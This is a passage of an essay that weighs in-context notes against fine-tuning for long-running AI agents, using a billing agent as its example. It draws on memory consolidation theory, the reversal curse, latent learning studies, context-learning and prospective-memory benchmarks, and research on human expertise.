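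A simplified case with a single weight shows why stopping early helps. Suppose a company wants to know how late each customer habitually pays, compared with the average customer. Across customers, this habit has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, in suitable units. The company has seen one payment from a new customer. That payment's lateness is the customer's habit plus random variation with variance N. The company estimates the habit as a fraction a of that lateness.

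With a = 0 the company learns nothing from the payment, and with a = 1 it assumes the customer will always be exactly that late. The estimate misses a share 1 − a of the true habit and takes in a share a of the noise, so the average squared error is

(1 − a)² + a²N.

This is smallest when a = 1/(1 + N).

| Noise variance N | Error if nothing is stored (a = 0) | Error if everything is stored (a = 1) | Best fraction a | Error at the best fraction |
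|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

When N is 4, storing the whole observation is four times as bad as ignoring it. If the customer paid ten days later than average, the best estimate is that they usually pay two days later than average. When N is 0.25, the estimate rises to eight days.

The fraction a corresponds to the amount of replay. If each replay closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the weight and the observation, two replays bring a to 0.19 and fifteen bring it to 0.79. Fifteen replays would be about right for the reliable payment and far too many for the noisy one.

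Unlike replays, new observations reduce noise. Averaging 16 separate payments cuts the noise variance to a sixteenth, so N falls from 4 to 0.25 and the best fraction rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The company should therefore trust a pattern seen in 16 payments much more than one payment reviewed 16 times.

To stop consolidating at the right point, a brain would need to judge how predictable an experience is. Sun and colleagues show that a system could hold back some examples and stop training when its predictions for those begin to get worse. It could also judge by how fast it learns at first, since early learning was faster when the teacher was less noisy. They doubt that the brain does exactly either, and suspect it uses rougher methods that sometimes go wrong.

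The theory also offers a new explanation for the conflicting patient data. In the model, damage to the notebook spared old memories of a predictable teacher, because the student had already learned them, but it removed old and recent memories of a noisy teacher about equally. Patterns of amnesia might therefore differ because researchers asked people or animals to remember different kinds of things. This is hard to check because nobody yet knows how to measure how predictable most real experiences are. A proper test would deliberately vary predictability and measure how much consolidates.

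### What should stay in the episodic store

Sun and colleagues give the example of a girl who spends a day at a lake with her father. Her brain should consolidate the facts that birds fly and strawberries taste sweet, because they will help her on other days, but not the fact that her father's shirt was the same colour as the strawberries. She may still remember the shirt, but that memory would always depend on her hippocampus.

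The theory predicts that even a rare or arbitrary fact should consolidate if it is completely reliable. Nothing about Paris makes it the obvious capital of France, yet it will be the capital the next time someone asks. The same applies to the customer with odd rounding, whose contract works the same way every month. The penguin simulation suggests only that learning the customer's rule safely would be slow. Quanta Magazine's *The Usefulness of a Memory Guides Where the Brain Saves It* summarises the theory as general rules in the neocortex and exceptions in the hippocampus, which is a useful first approximation but doesn't account for reliable exceptions.

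For the billing software, the theory implies that one-off events should stay in the episodic store. If finance once approved a refund as a favour, that shouldn't make the next refund more likely, but someone may need the record when the customer mentions it. Events should also stay there if the learner can't see their causes or if their pattern is too complex for it to learn, since Sun and colleagues found that both act like noise. If discounts depend on phone calls the agent never hears about, training on past discounts will partly teach it chance patterns. Once it can read summaries of the calls, the same discounts may become predictable and worth learning.

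The theory assumes the teacher's rule never changes, so it doesn't cover tax rates. A rate can be reliable for years and then be wrong from the first of April. Predictability alone would favour storing the rate in the weights, but a note is much easier to correct.

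## How learning in context and learning in weights generalise

A model can learn very different things from the same sentence depending on whether it reads the sentence in its context or is trained on it. Suppose a company wants its billing agent to use a lesson next month. It can save the lesson as a note and have the harness put the note in the model's context. Researchers call this in-context learning, and the model benefits for as long as the note is there. The company can instead fine-tune the model, which means training the finished model further on new examples so that the lesson changes its weights.

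### The reversal curse

A model trained on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" can usually answer "Who did Plato teach?", but it often can't answer "Who taught Aristotle?" unless other training texts state the fact in the reverse order. When the sentence is in its context, the same model easily answers both questions. Lukas Berglund and colleagues published this finding in 2024 and called it the reversal curse.

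A company could run into this quickly. An agent fine-tuned on "customer 4417 has the contract with odd rounding" might describe customer 4417's contract correctly but fail to name the customer when asked who has odd rounding.

### Latent learning

In a classic experiment, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When researchers later returned them to the maze hungry or thirsty, they rushed to the food or water. The rats had learned where the food and water were before they needed either, which psychologists call latent learning. Damage to the hippocampus impairs latent learning in some experiments.

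Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that models often fail to use what they learned in their weights for a task other than the one they trained on, and that the reversal curse is one example. When a model trains on a text x with a task t, training adjusts the weights until the model answers t correctly. A different task t′ might need the same text, and the model may know how to do t′ whenever x is in its context. But training never corrected an answer to t′ about x, so nothing made the weights store x in a form that suits t′. Retrieval avoids this problem by putting x back in the context.

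They tested the idea by training small models from scratch. The clearest test used 4,096 invented codes, each with a name and a table that translated 40 symbols. The training texts for each code included the table, messages encoded with the table in view, and messages encoded without it. For some codes, certain symbols appeared in the table but never in an encoded message. After training, the model could recite these tables from memory, and it could encode the unpractised symbols when the table was in its context. Without the table, its accuracy on messages made of those symbols was close to zero.

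| Task | What training left out | Weights alone | With ideal retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes | Using some symbols of a known code | Close to zero | High |
| Reversals | 200 of 20,000 facts in reverse order | Close to zero | High |
| Facts about categories | Reversals and other inferences | Fairly good when similar facts gave the answer away, worse otherwise | Slightly to moderately better |
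| Mazes | 5 of 20 objects as destinations | Low | Clearly better, but far from perfect |

The maze agents had passed the five objects many times on the way to other destinations. In one version, training also made them reconstruct everything they saw, so they weren't simply ignoring the objects.

"Ideal retrieval" means the researchers always supplied at least one relevant text, usually among several irrelevant ones, in both training and testing. These results therefore show what a perfect search could add. When they supplied only irrelevant texts, the gain on reversals disappeared.

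Retrieval also depended on a skill stored in the weights. The training data for the reversal task included some texts that stated a fact in both directions, so the model could practise reversing a statement in its context. Without those texts, accuracy with ideal retrieval was only about 12%, and about 6% in the same experiment with codes. Large language models get plenty of this practice from ordinary text, so they probably start with much of the skill.

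Learning in weights does sometimes generalise. If most birds in the training data have wings, a model can guess that eagles do too. In another experiment, researchers trained models on separate statements that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. Some models then answered in German when told to respond as Latent's AI. But success rates in experiments of this kind are usually low.

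With retrieval, nobody has to know in advance what a record will be used for. In March, the billing agent writes its note about late confirmations to prevent double charges. In June, someone in finance asks why takings on the last day of each month look too low. The same note explains why, because some of those charges only count once the provider confirms them the next month. Fine-tuning on the March complaints might have taught the model to check for pending charges but nothing about monthly takings. However, the agent still has to find the note, which doesn't mention month-end.

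James McClelland, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier argued that the brain's fast store mainly protects against overwriting. These experiments suggest that a brain would benefit from keeping episodes even if overwriting were not a problem.

### The same facts by both routes

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier study from the same group. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a large commercial model, the same information either in its context or through fine-tuning. They used invented facts so that the model couldn't already know the answers.

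One set of facts, from Berglund and colleagues, described fictional celebrities such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For some celebrities, the name always came before the description. The test gave the description and compared the model's score for the right name with its scores for three wrong ones. The model was almost always right with all the facts in its context, but after fine-tuning it was almost always wrong, which is worse than guessing. Fine-tuning had trained it to produce other celebrities' names after their descriptions, and it scored those names higher whatever the question was.

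The advantage of context was smaller in some of the other tests:

- **Comparisons.** The model learned statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had to choose the correct reversal. Context was better, but by less than with the celebrities.
- **Syllogisms.** From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model had to conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance and context did much better still.
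- **A web of related facts.** The researchers took real knowledge about 110 categories of animals and objects and replaced the words with nonsense. Context was moderately better. Fine-tuning alone now managed some reversals, probably because related facts offered another way to the answer. Both routes did poorly on categories about which the training data gave only one fact.
- **A made-up procedure.** The model learned rules for transforming expressions, loosely based on calculus, and had to combine them in new ways. Context was better, especially when there were few examples.

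For the largest sets of facts, the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in the context, because additional text interfered with the model's performance.

They also found a way to make fine-tuning generalise better. They had a model read the training documents in context and write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, which they added to the training data. Fine-tuning on the larger set almost matched learning in context on the celebrity test and beat it on many of the others. So weights can hold a reversed fact, but ordinary fine-tuning often doesn't put it there. However, someone has to decide beforehand which consequences to write out, and a company preparing the March complaints for training might not think to include monthly takings.

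Lampinen and colleagues tested only one model, which is now old, and the nonsense words may have made learning from context harder. But several research groups had already found the reversal curse in other models, so the basic contrast is probably real.

### Where fine-tuning does as well or better

Other comparisons favour fine-tuning more. Early studies found that fine-tuned models generalised poorly to unfamiliar kinds of data, but those studies compared models of different sizes. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) tested fine-tuning and in-context learning with the same models and the same number of examples, and found that fine-tuned models could generalise well to such data.

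*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods on formal languages, sets of strings that follow exact grammar rules. Fine-tuning did better on new strings of the kind the model had learned from, and the two did equally well on strings of a different kind. In-context learning was more sensitive to which symbols the language used, even when the grammar was the same.

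These results are consistent with the reversal curse, because handling a new string from a familiar grammar requires the model to do what it practised, while answering a reversed question requires something it did not practise. An agent that sorts thousands of similar log entries may therefore gain more from fine-tuning than one that answers unexpected questions about a few contracts.

### A theorem in favour of weights

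Xu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for when learning in weights should need fewer examples. Suppose the billing software has 40 contract terms, such as a yearly discount, a free trial or a tax exemption, and a correct invoice depends on how two of them interact. There are 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 possible pairs.

The agent's store holds worked examples for n of the N possible pairs. The theorem generously assumes that the agent always finds a stored example and applies it correctly. For any other pair, the agent has to work out the answer from examples of different pairs, and its accuracy there is at most ā. Its accuracy over all pairs is then at most

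n/N + (1 − n/N)ā.

To reach a target accuracy T, the agent therefore needs at least

n = N(T − ā)/(1 − ā)

stored pairs. With ā = 60% and a target of 90%, that is 780 × 0.3/0.4 = 585. The agent would get all 585 stored pairs right and 117 of the other 195, which makes 702 out of 780, or 90%.

| Highest accuracy on pairs without an example (ā) | Stored pairs needed for 90% overall |
|---|---|
| 0% | 702 |
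| 60% | 585 |
| 80% | 390 |
| 85% | 260 |
| 90% or more | 0 |

The number of stored pairs the agent needs grows roughly with the square of the number of terms. With 80 terms and a cap of 60%, it would need 2,370 pairs.

A trained learner may need far fewer examples if one rule covers all the pairs. In Xu and colleagues' example, each concept is a number, and the answer for a and b is the remainder when ab + c is divided by a known prime number. Only the constant c is unknown. If the prime is 97 and the answer for 7 and 9 is 74, then 63 + c must leave a remainder of 74, so c is 11, and this one example is enough to work out the answer for every other pair. More realistically, each of the 40 terms might change the invoice by its own fixed amount, and about 40 well-chosen pairs would be enough to find all the amounts.

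In general, the number of examples that suffices for a suitable learner is of the order of

(d log(1/δ) + log(1/β))/δ,

where δ is the error rate the company will accept, β is the accepted chance that learning fails, and d measures how many different rules the learner has to choose between. The number of pairs doesn't appear in the formula. It matters only if more terms also make the rule more complicated.

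The theorem is correct, but it makes an uneven comparison between a limited context learner and a trained learner that already knows the form of the rule and reliably finds the version that fits. Fine-tuning a language model doesn't guarantee that it will find that version, as the reversal curse shows. An agent with frozen weights could also work out that c is 11 by the same subtraction and write it in a note. With 40 unknown amounts, it could write a short program to solve the equations. Its accuracy on new pairs would then be close to 100%, and the bound would no longer apply.

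Training can't help either if the pairs follow no rule. If a salesperson negotiated every combination of terms separately, training on 500 examples wouldn't help an agent predict the other 280.

Xu and colleagues do not claim that weights are always better, and they report no experiment that compares the two routes on frontier models with equal computing power. The nearest evidence they cite is a 2026 study in which agents did better when they stored lessons from past attempts in weights instead of in text, especially on new types of question. They say they would be proved wrong about performance in a given field if a frozen agent kept matching an updated one on new combinations, with the same experience and resources. Whether the theorem matters for a particular job therefore depends on ā, which people can measure.

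### How well models learn new rules from context

For *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 500 contexts full of material that models were unlikely to have learned in training, such as the laws of an invented country, new programming languages, product manuals and experimental data. Without the contexts, a model solved fewer than 1% of the 1,899 tasks. With them, ten leading models of the time solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

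These figures understate how well the models did, because an answer passed only if it met every requirement, and tasks had about 17 on average. In one task, the context was the manual for a fleet of delivery drones. A user wanted to send dangerous goods in gusting wind and demanded a command that would override the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro rightly refused, because the manual contained no such command. But it left the required airspace request out of the safe procedure it offered, and didn't specify which drone to send or where. The answer met two of the four requirements, so it failed.

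In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that such near misses were typical. GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual requirements but completed only 22.6% of the tasks. In three-quarters of the cases where it missed just one requirement, that requirement was a local rule about how to answer, such as a prescribed label or a check for a special case. Nearly all these rules were in the context, but the user's question seldom hinted at them.

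This may be why better searching hardly helped. Zhong and colleagues tried twelve methods that retrieve, reorganise or double-check information, and none beat giving the model the full context by more than a point. They then had the model list the rules that a valid answer must follow, answer, check the answer against the list and correct it. This raised GPT-5.1 to 28.1% and Gemini 3 Pro from 16.1% to 22.3%. A billing agent faces the same difficulty when a customer asks for a refund and doesn't mention that finance must approve it.

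On CL-bench, models did worst when they had to discover a rule from data or work inside a simulated environment. They solved 11.8% of these tasks on average, about 6 points below the other tasks. Discovering a rule from data is the part of the benchmark closest to what the theorem's ā measures, since most other tasks state the rules outright. But ā would be higher than 11.8% if the job needed only one correct number instead of a long answer with no mistakes.

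Dou and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as inputs grew longer in every model they examined. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower on inputs over 120,000 tokens than on inputs under 15,000. Longer inputs may come with harder questions, so length might not explain the whole decline.

The effect of interrelated material is harder to isolate, but results on legal tasks are suggestive. Models did much better at finding and applying a stated provision than at advising on a case, which required weighing evidence and several principles. The gap was more than 25 points for Qwen 3 Max. If billing work is similar, an agent may apply one tax rule reliably and still struggle when a discount, a cancellation and a change of tax rate all affect the same invoice.

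### The limit can move

Later results on CL-bench are only a little better. *Learning to Learn from Context* (AllSpark Team, 2026), published in September, reports a highest score of 27.6%, for Hy4-preview. Its main result is that a much smaller model improved from 13.7% to 24.6% after training on about 10,000 questions about public documents. The researchers had changed the names and numbers in each document, so that a model relying on its memory of the original would get the answers wrong. The smaller model's scores on tests of general knowledge hardly changed, so the training had apparently improved its use of new text without teaching it many new facts.

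A company could therefore raise ā by changing the weights before the agent starts work, or by switching to a model whose developer has already done so. The agent could then learn more from its notes while its weights stay frozen.

The limit has almost disappeared on games for the strongest models. Each ARC-AGI-3 game shows the player a grid of coloured squares and a set of possible actions, but not the rules or the goal. A score of 100% means finishing every level with no more actions than a person needed on a first attempt. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best verified score was 0.51%. By July 24 it was 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Several smaller models released that autumn still scored between 0.2% and 6%.

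Some of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores came from better handling of the context. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. Keeping that reasoning and turning on compaction tripled the score without changing the weights, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 99.9% (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*) and needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out a solution (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). GPT-6.2 reached 100%, but only with a special set-up (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

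Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a harness that has the model write down each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far and use it to plan. With the harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13% to 95%, and a combination of two Claude models reached 99%. When a game went badly, the researchers reran it at a higher setting or with a stronger model and counted the better score, which inflates the results somewhat. The results still show that a frozen model can gain a lot from turning scattered observations into an explicit rule.

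It is unclear why models do so much better on these games than on CL-bench. The CL-bench results above don't include GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, so newer models may account for part of the difference. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. But a player who guesses a rule wrongly in these games can find out on the next move, which CL-bench and much office work don't allow. The games are also small and self-contained, so success on them doesn't show that a model can keep track of six months of interacting contract rules.

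### When each route wins

Context is the better choice when a lesson may later be useful for a different purpose, when there are only a few examples, or when the facts may change. It works best if someone can state the rule in words or code and the agent can reliably find it. For example, a sentence in the context covers the contract with odd rounding. The agent can apply that sentence in both directions, and it is easy to delete when the contract ends.

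Training the weights is the better choice when an agent will face the same kind of task many times, has plenty of examples and can't reduce them to a short rule. Telling harmless log warnings from serious ones might be such a task, and some human expertise may be similar. The agent could keep a few hundred labelled warnings in its context, but they would take up space in every session, and accuracy tends to fall as the context grows. Fine-tuning could use many thousands of examples. If the agent also has to answer unusual questions about the warnings, the training data should include such questions, or the agent should keep the original records.

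The theorem suggests testing the agent and trying other fixes before paying for training. The manager could take 100 past invoices with combinations of terms that aren't in the agent's store and count how many it gets right with its notes. If it gets 93 right and the company needs 90, the theorem gives no reason to change the weights. If it gets 60 right, the engineers could first have it list the relevant rules before each invoice, or turn the calculation into a program. If it still falls short, training is worth trying, provided the contract terms follow a rule that a model could learn.

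## Which long jobs need weight-level learning

A manager deciding whether a long job needs weight-level learning has to judge each skill in the job separately. Six months of billing work, for example, involves remembering that one customer's contract has odd rounding, following the month-end checklist, telling harmless log warnings from serious ones, and deciding whether a strange total matters. An agent may manage some of these tasks from notes but do the rest badly unless its weights change.

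### Five questions for each competence

1. Can someone write down what the agent has to learn? A sentence, a set of examples or a program will do. "Round each line of this customer's invoice down" passes. "This total looks wrong" doesn't, unless somebody can say why.
2. Can the agent tell when it needs the lesson? During a refund, it will probably search for notes on refunds. When a customer mentions having moved to Norway, it may not realise that it has a note about tax.
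3. Does the lesson fit in the context window along with everything else the step requires? One contract fits. All the code, its history and every contract may not.
4. Does the lesson have to work fast, at every step?
5. Did training before release already supply the underlying skill? An agent that can program has to learn only what is peculiar to this software.

Notes should suffice if the first three answers are yes and rereading them is practical for the agent. If the agent has the right note but doesn't use it when it should, engineers can often solve the problem by changing the harness. Changing the weights helps when notes work but are slow, bulky or unreliable. It is necessary only when nobody can write the lesson down and training didn't supply the skill. Some skills have to stay marked "unknown" because there isn't enough evidence to classify them.

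The fourth question rules out notes less often than one might expect. Suppose a guide to the log warnings takes up 5,000 tokens and the agent checks 3,000 warnings a day. Rereading the guide for every warning would use 15 million tokens a day, but checking the warnings in batches of 100 would use only 150,000. Speed is a good reason to change the weights mainly when the agent can't work in batches, as when it must approve card payments while customers wait.

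### Facts, checklists and house style

People need a special skill to remember many particular facts without notes. Stevens (1993), in *An observation of skilled memory in waitresses*, mentions a waiter who could remember up to 20 meal orders, and describes how skilled waiters tie each order to the customer or their seat. An agent can store 20 orders as 20 lines of text, and can store contract terms and customers' preferences just as easily. Even Xu and colleagues, who want agents to learn in their weights too, would keep information in an external store if it changes quickly or concerns a single user.

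Notes also work well for written procedures, because an agent can read the month-end checklist and start, without the months of drill that H.D. needed. The agent may still skip a step, so the engineers should turn the fixed parts of the checklist into a program.

House conventions are harder because often nobody has written them down, but the company's code is full of examples. *RAG or Fine-tuning?* (2025) compares retrieval (RAG) with fine-tuning on a company's private code. In one case, a model completing a line that dealt with a configuration file predicted a plausible command, Read(conf), instead of the company's own, SetFileIfUnset. Fine-tuning on the company's code fixed the error, and so did retrieving a similar piece of code into the context. *A Deep Dive into Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Code Completion* (2025) tested retrieval with 1,669 internal code repositories from the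 makers of the messaging app WeChat. Retrieval by simple word matching worked consistently well across models.

*When More Retrieval Hurts* (2025) found that fine-tuning improved all three small models it tested on code review, in which a model comments on a proposed change. Retrieval gave the largest gains, but it added less to models that were already fine-tuned, so the two methods probably teach some of the same things. The scores measured how closely the wording matched human reviewers' comments, which rewards house style more than good judgment. Examples in the context are therefore an easier way to teach conventions and worth trying first, and fine-tuning is a reasonable next step if the agent keeps breaking the same ones.

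### Remembering to do something later

Billing work involves many promises, such as ending a customer's discount on the first of March unless they renew. Psychologists call the ability to carry out such intentions at the right time prospective memory.

Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, tested it in a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step, a model chose an everyday activity and decided whether any task from earlier was now due. Some tasks depended on a clock, an inbox or another source that the model had to think of checking. The score penalises missed tasks and false alarms alike:

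2 × correct actions / (2 × correct actions + false alarms + misses).

If ten tasks are due and an agent does eight of them, along with four that aren't due, it scores 16/22, or 73%.

The best of eight set-ups let the agent turn on periodic reminders to check for changes. It averaged 65.1% across eight models, and GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% with it. The models did no more than half of the tasks left over from an earlier day under any set-up. Automatic reminders every half hour worked slightly worse than no reminders, because false alarms across the eight models rose from 199 to 489.

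A better record helped much more. Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, had the model turn each promise into an entry with a trigger, an action and a status. For the discount, the trigger is the first of March, the action is to end it, and the status is "pending". At every step, the model checks whether anything new changes or cancels an entry. Ordinary code then removes entries that can't be due yet. Before acting, the model checks any outside sources that the remaining entries depend on.

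With this system, DeepSeek-Chat's score on the same simulated week rose from 67.7% to 82.9%. It missed none of the seven tasks from earlier days, after missing four without the system. Six ordinary memory systems, which mostly search for notes similar to the current situation, had all lowered its score. The weights stayed frozen, so the gain came entirely from the record and the code around it. However, one simulated week is a small test, and *PM-Bench* gives the tasks in plain words.

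It is harder to act on a remark that nobody labelled as a reminder. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with conversations in which a user might mention that a cello is in the taxi's boot and later say only that they have arrived. When asked directly where the cello was, leading models were right about 98% of the time, even in conversations of 100,000 tokens. Without a question, GPT-4.1 gave the needed warning in 73% of short conversations and 51% of those with 40,000 tokens. GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, did so in 98% and 93%. But when the user had already dealt with the risk, it correctly stayed silent in only 44% of the short conversations.

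Some of the test cases come from programming, such as a login check that someone turned off for debugging and might forget to turn back on before release. A billing agent could make the same mistake with the approval check on refunds. Searching its notes may not help, because in three of the benchmark's five categories, nearly all the later remarks shared no important words with the earlier ones. GPT-4.1 did worse with retrieval than with the whole conversation in its context. A memory system that kept a few critical facts always in its context did slightly better than either. The agent's engineers could do the same with the few most important risks.

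*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) describes the further difficulty that the right action may depend on evidence that arrives after the agent forms the intention. A promise to "sort out the refund when finance replies" can't specify the action, because nobody knows yet what finance will say. The agent has to work out what to do once the reply arrives, but this mostly takes reasoning it already learned in training. Notes are probably enough for explicit promises, as long as code keeps track of them. For unlabelled risks, a newer or more careful model may help more than months of experience with one company.

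### What experts remember

The best argument for changing the weights comes from human expertise. People who have done a job for years see at once what matters, and they don't seem to do it by consciously recalling what they've learned.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tested how well a master, a strong amateur and a beginner remembered chess positions. Each looked at a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it. With positions from the middle of real games, which had about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master had no advantage, and all three did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. In later experiments, however, strong players kept a small advantage on random boards.

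Chase and Simon concluded that a chess master's short-term memory is no larger than anyone else's. A master remembers about five chunks, which are familiar groups of four or five pieces, while a beginner has to remember each piece separately. Similarly, according to CogSci Summaries, Shneiderman found that expert programmers were better at remembering lines from a meaningful program but not from a nonsense one.

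An agent's context window holds the whole chess position, so it doesn't need chunks to keep 25 pieces in mind, but it still has to recognise what it is reading. It arrives at the company like a chess master who has studied millions of games, but none from this club. It will immediately recognise an ordinary payment retry, and most billing software consists of such parts, but it would have to learn the company's own oddities.

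The best-known case of someone acquiring such a memory is a student called S.F., who listened to random digits, one per second, and repeated them in order. *Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980) reports that his span rose from 7 digits, which is about average, to about 80 after more than 250 hours of practice over two years. On the fourth day he explained that he had reached his limit, but on the fifth his span jumped. S.F. was a good long-distance runner, and he had started to turn groups of digits into running times. For example, he remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile.

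Chase and Ericsson then gave him digit sequences that couldn't be read as running times. On his first attempts that day he fell back almost to his starting level, and his average span for the session was 20% lower than usual. Sequences made up entirely of running times raised his average by 27%. After three months of practice with digits, he could still repeat only about six consonants.

S.F.'s method was easy to write down. A computer program with a few simple rules could predict how he would code 85% to 95% of the sequences. But a person can't use such rules at full speed just from reading them. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* describes two people with average memories who were explicitly taught a method of this kind and still trained for dozens of sessions.

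An agent can often apply a written rule the first time it reads it, using extra tokens where a person would need hours of practice. That people need years to master something is therefore weak evidence that an agent's weights have to change. Practice would matter more for a skill that nobody can reduce to rules, such as telling log warnings apart by dozens of small signs.

Perception and movement are the clearest cases of this kind. Henry Molaison got better at mirror drawing without remembering the practice, and nobody could have explained to him in a note how to move the pencil. A robot that has to correct its grip many times a second can't look up each correction either. Unless the robot already has the skill from training, or an engineer can program it, its controller has to learn. The billing job requires almost no learning of this sort. The agent may have to read scanned contracts,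 but it could already do that when it started.

### Knowing the details and understanding the system

In 1995, K. Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed that experts learn to use long-term memory as an extension of working memory, which they called long-term working memory. Experts store new information quickly by linking it to what they know and attaching cues that they can produce again when they need it. Delaney explains in *The Role of Long-Term Working Memory and Template Theory* (2018) that this means anticipating how they will use the information. The theory explains why even long, demanding interruptions do chess players little harm. The rival template theory holds that experts acquire large patterns with empty slots. A chess template might contain 12 pieces and leave room for common variations. Delaney thinks the field may need both theories, or a new one.

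On either account, an agent can use an external store to keep information, but not to anticipate which information it will need. In its first month, the agent doesn't know which details of this company's billing will matter in its fifth. It should therefore keep the original records as well as its own summaries, so it can look up details it didn't think to note.

Starting a job as an expert also has a drawback. Delaney cites evidence that the first pattern chess masters recognise can keep them from considering others. An agent that has seen thousands of billing systems may take the odd rounding for a common bug and "fix" it. A code comment beside the calculation would protect against this better than a note the agent has to search for.

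Delaney describes another experiment, in which a woman who had never played chess learned to memorise positions in 50 hours. She could put the pieces back on the board, but what she had learned was no use for playing. This is a reason not to judge an agent's understanding by its recall alone. An agent might correctly say which file calculates tax and still not foresee that a change to discounts will affect refunds and the month's reported revenue.

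This kind of mental model, of a large system whose parts affect one another, is the most important unknown in the billing job. If a line of code takes about ten tokens, a window of a million tokens holds at most 100,000 lines, with no room for anything else. Accuracy also tends to fall as inputs get longer. Some people therefore expect agents to need weight-level learning, since an engineer who knows the system well doesn't have to reread it before every change.

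On the other hand, an agent reads far faster than an engineer. It can trace which parts of the code use the discount, run the tests and ignore the rest of the code. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem worked on something much larger than any context window, but they could rely on short, exact statements of what each part did. A billing system with clearly separated parts and good tests is closer to that than one in which every calculation has hidden dependencies on several others. The manager may therefore get more from tidying up the software than from training the agent.

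### A new way of seeing a field

Experts also classify problems differently from beginners. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to sort 24 physics problems by how they would solve them. Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average, but the undergraduates grouped problems that involved the same objects, such as blocks on a slope, while the doctoral students grouped problems that depended on the same law, such as the conservation of energy. The doctoral students took 45 seconds per problem and the undergraduates took 30.

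In a second experiment, an undergraduate put two problems under "conservation of energy" because they mentioned energy, although their solutions depended mainly on the conservation of momentum. He had taken the course and knew the name of the law, but he couldn't tell when it applied. However, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices* that superficial similarities misled experts too, and that novices could use principles.

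Xu and colleagues cite the physics study by Chi and colleagues in support of weight-level learning, because becoming an expert reorganises what a person knows. But that study compared people at different stages of expertise and did not test how they moved from one stage to another. An agent has also already learned from physics textbooks, so it probably sorts physics problems more like the study's doctoral students from the start.

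The agent lacks the equivalent categories for this company. Two customers may both write that they "paid twice", though one extra charge came from a late confirmation and the other from a second subscription the customer forgot. Someone can write down these categories and tell the agent to check the payment log before choosing one, which would keep it from making the undergraduate's mistake of classifying problems by their surface features.

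Notes may not be enough when a whole field is new. If a model trained only on texts from a century ago had a library of modern physics in its context, each new concept would depend on others that it had also just read about, and it would have to work through them again in every session. Training it on the library seems much more promising. This is only an intuition, but it is a good reason to expect that agents doing original science over many years will need to learn in their weights. The same reason rarely applies to billing, which hardly ever requires a new way of thinking about the whole field.

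### Judgment when feedback is slow

The research on chess and memory for digits provides little evidence about judgment when feedback is slow. S.F. found out within minutes whether he had remembered a sequence correctly, but an engineer who decides that a small unexplained difference at month-end is harmless may not hear about it again until an audit.

Changing the weights wouldn't solve this, because training also requires feedback on which decisions were right. Training on only six month-ends would risk teaching the agent the noise, as in Sun and colleagues' model of consolidation. The agent would learn better from thousands of month-ends at other companies, but that training would happen before release. The manager can speed up the feedback by having an accountant review the agent's decisions each month and write down the reasons for every correction.

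### Can everything be kept as text or code?

Some people object that agents never need weight-level learning, because they can store anything worth learning in a note or a program. Programs are especially good for storing skills, since they do the same thing every time and take up no room in the context while they run. Xu and colleagues accept that rules and programs in the context can generalise well.

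The objection is right about most of the billing job, but some lessons don't get written down, such as an engineer's sense that a total looks wrong. Instead of a rule, the agent could store past totals and compare new ones with them, which would help if the pattern shows up in the numbers. Even a written lesson is useless if the agent doesn't see that it applies, just as the undergraduate didn't see that the law of conservation of momentum applied.

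Programs also need something to choose and combine them. Xu and colleagues give the example of Voyager, an agent that saves its skills as code but still depends on its frozen model to combine them in new ways. If the model is bad at combining them, a larger collection of programs won't necessarily help.

Taken to the extreme, the objection becomes true by definition. The company could train a small classifier on its log warnings and let the agent run it as a tool. One could call the classifier code because it is a file outside the language model, but its weights came from training on the company's experience. Xu and colleagues similarly count a search system as learning if it keeps adjusting itself to experience. The label doesn't much matter to the manager, because a separate classifier brings many of the benefits of training on the warnings, and a mistake in it can't damage the agent's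 programming or English skills.

### The billing job, sorted

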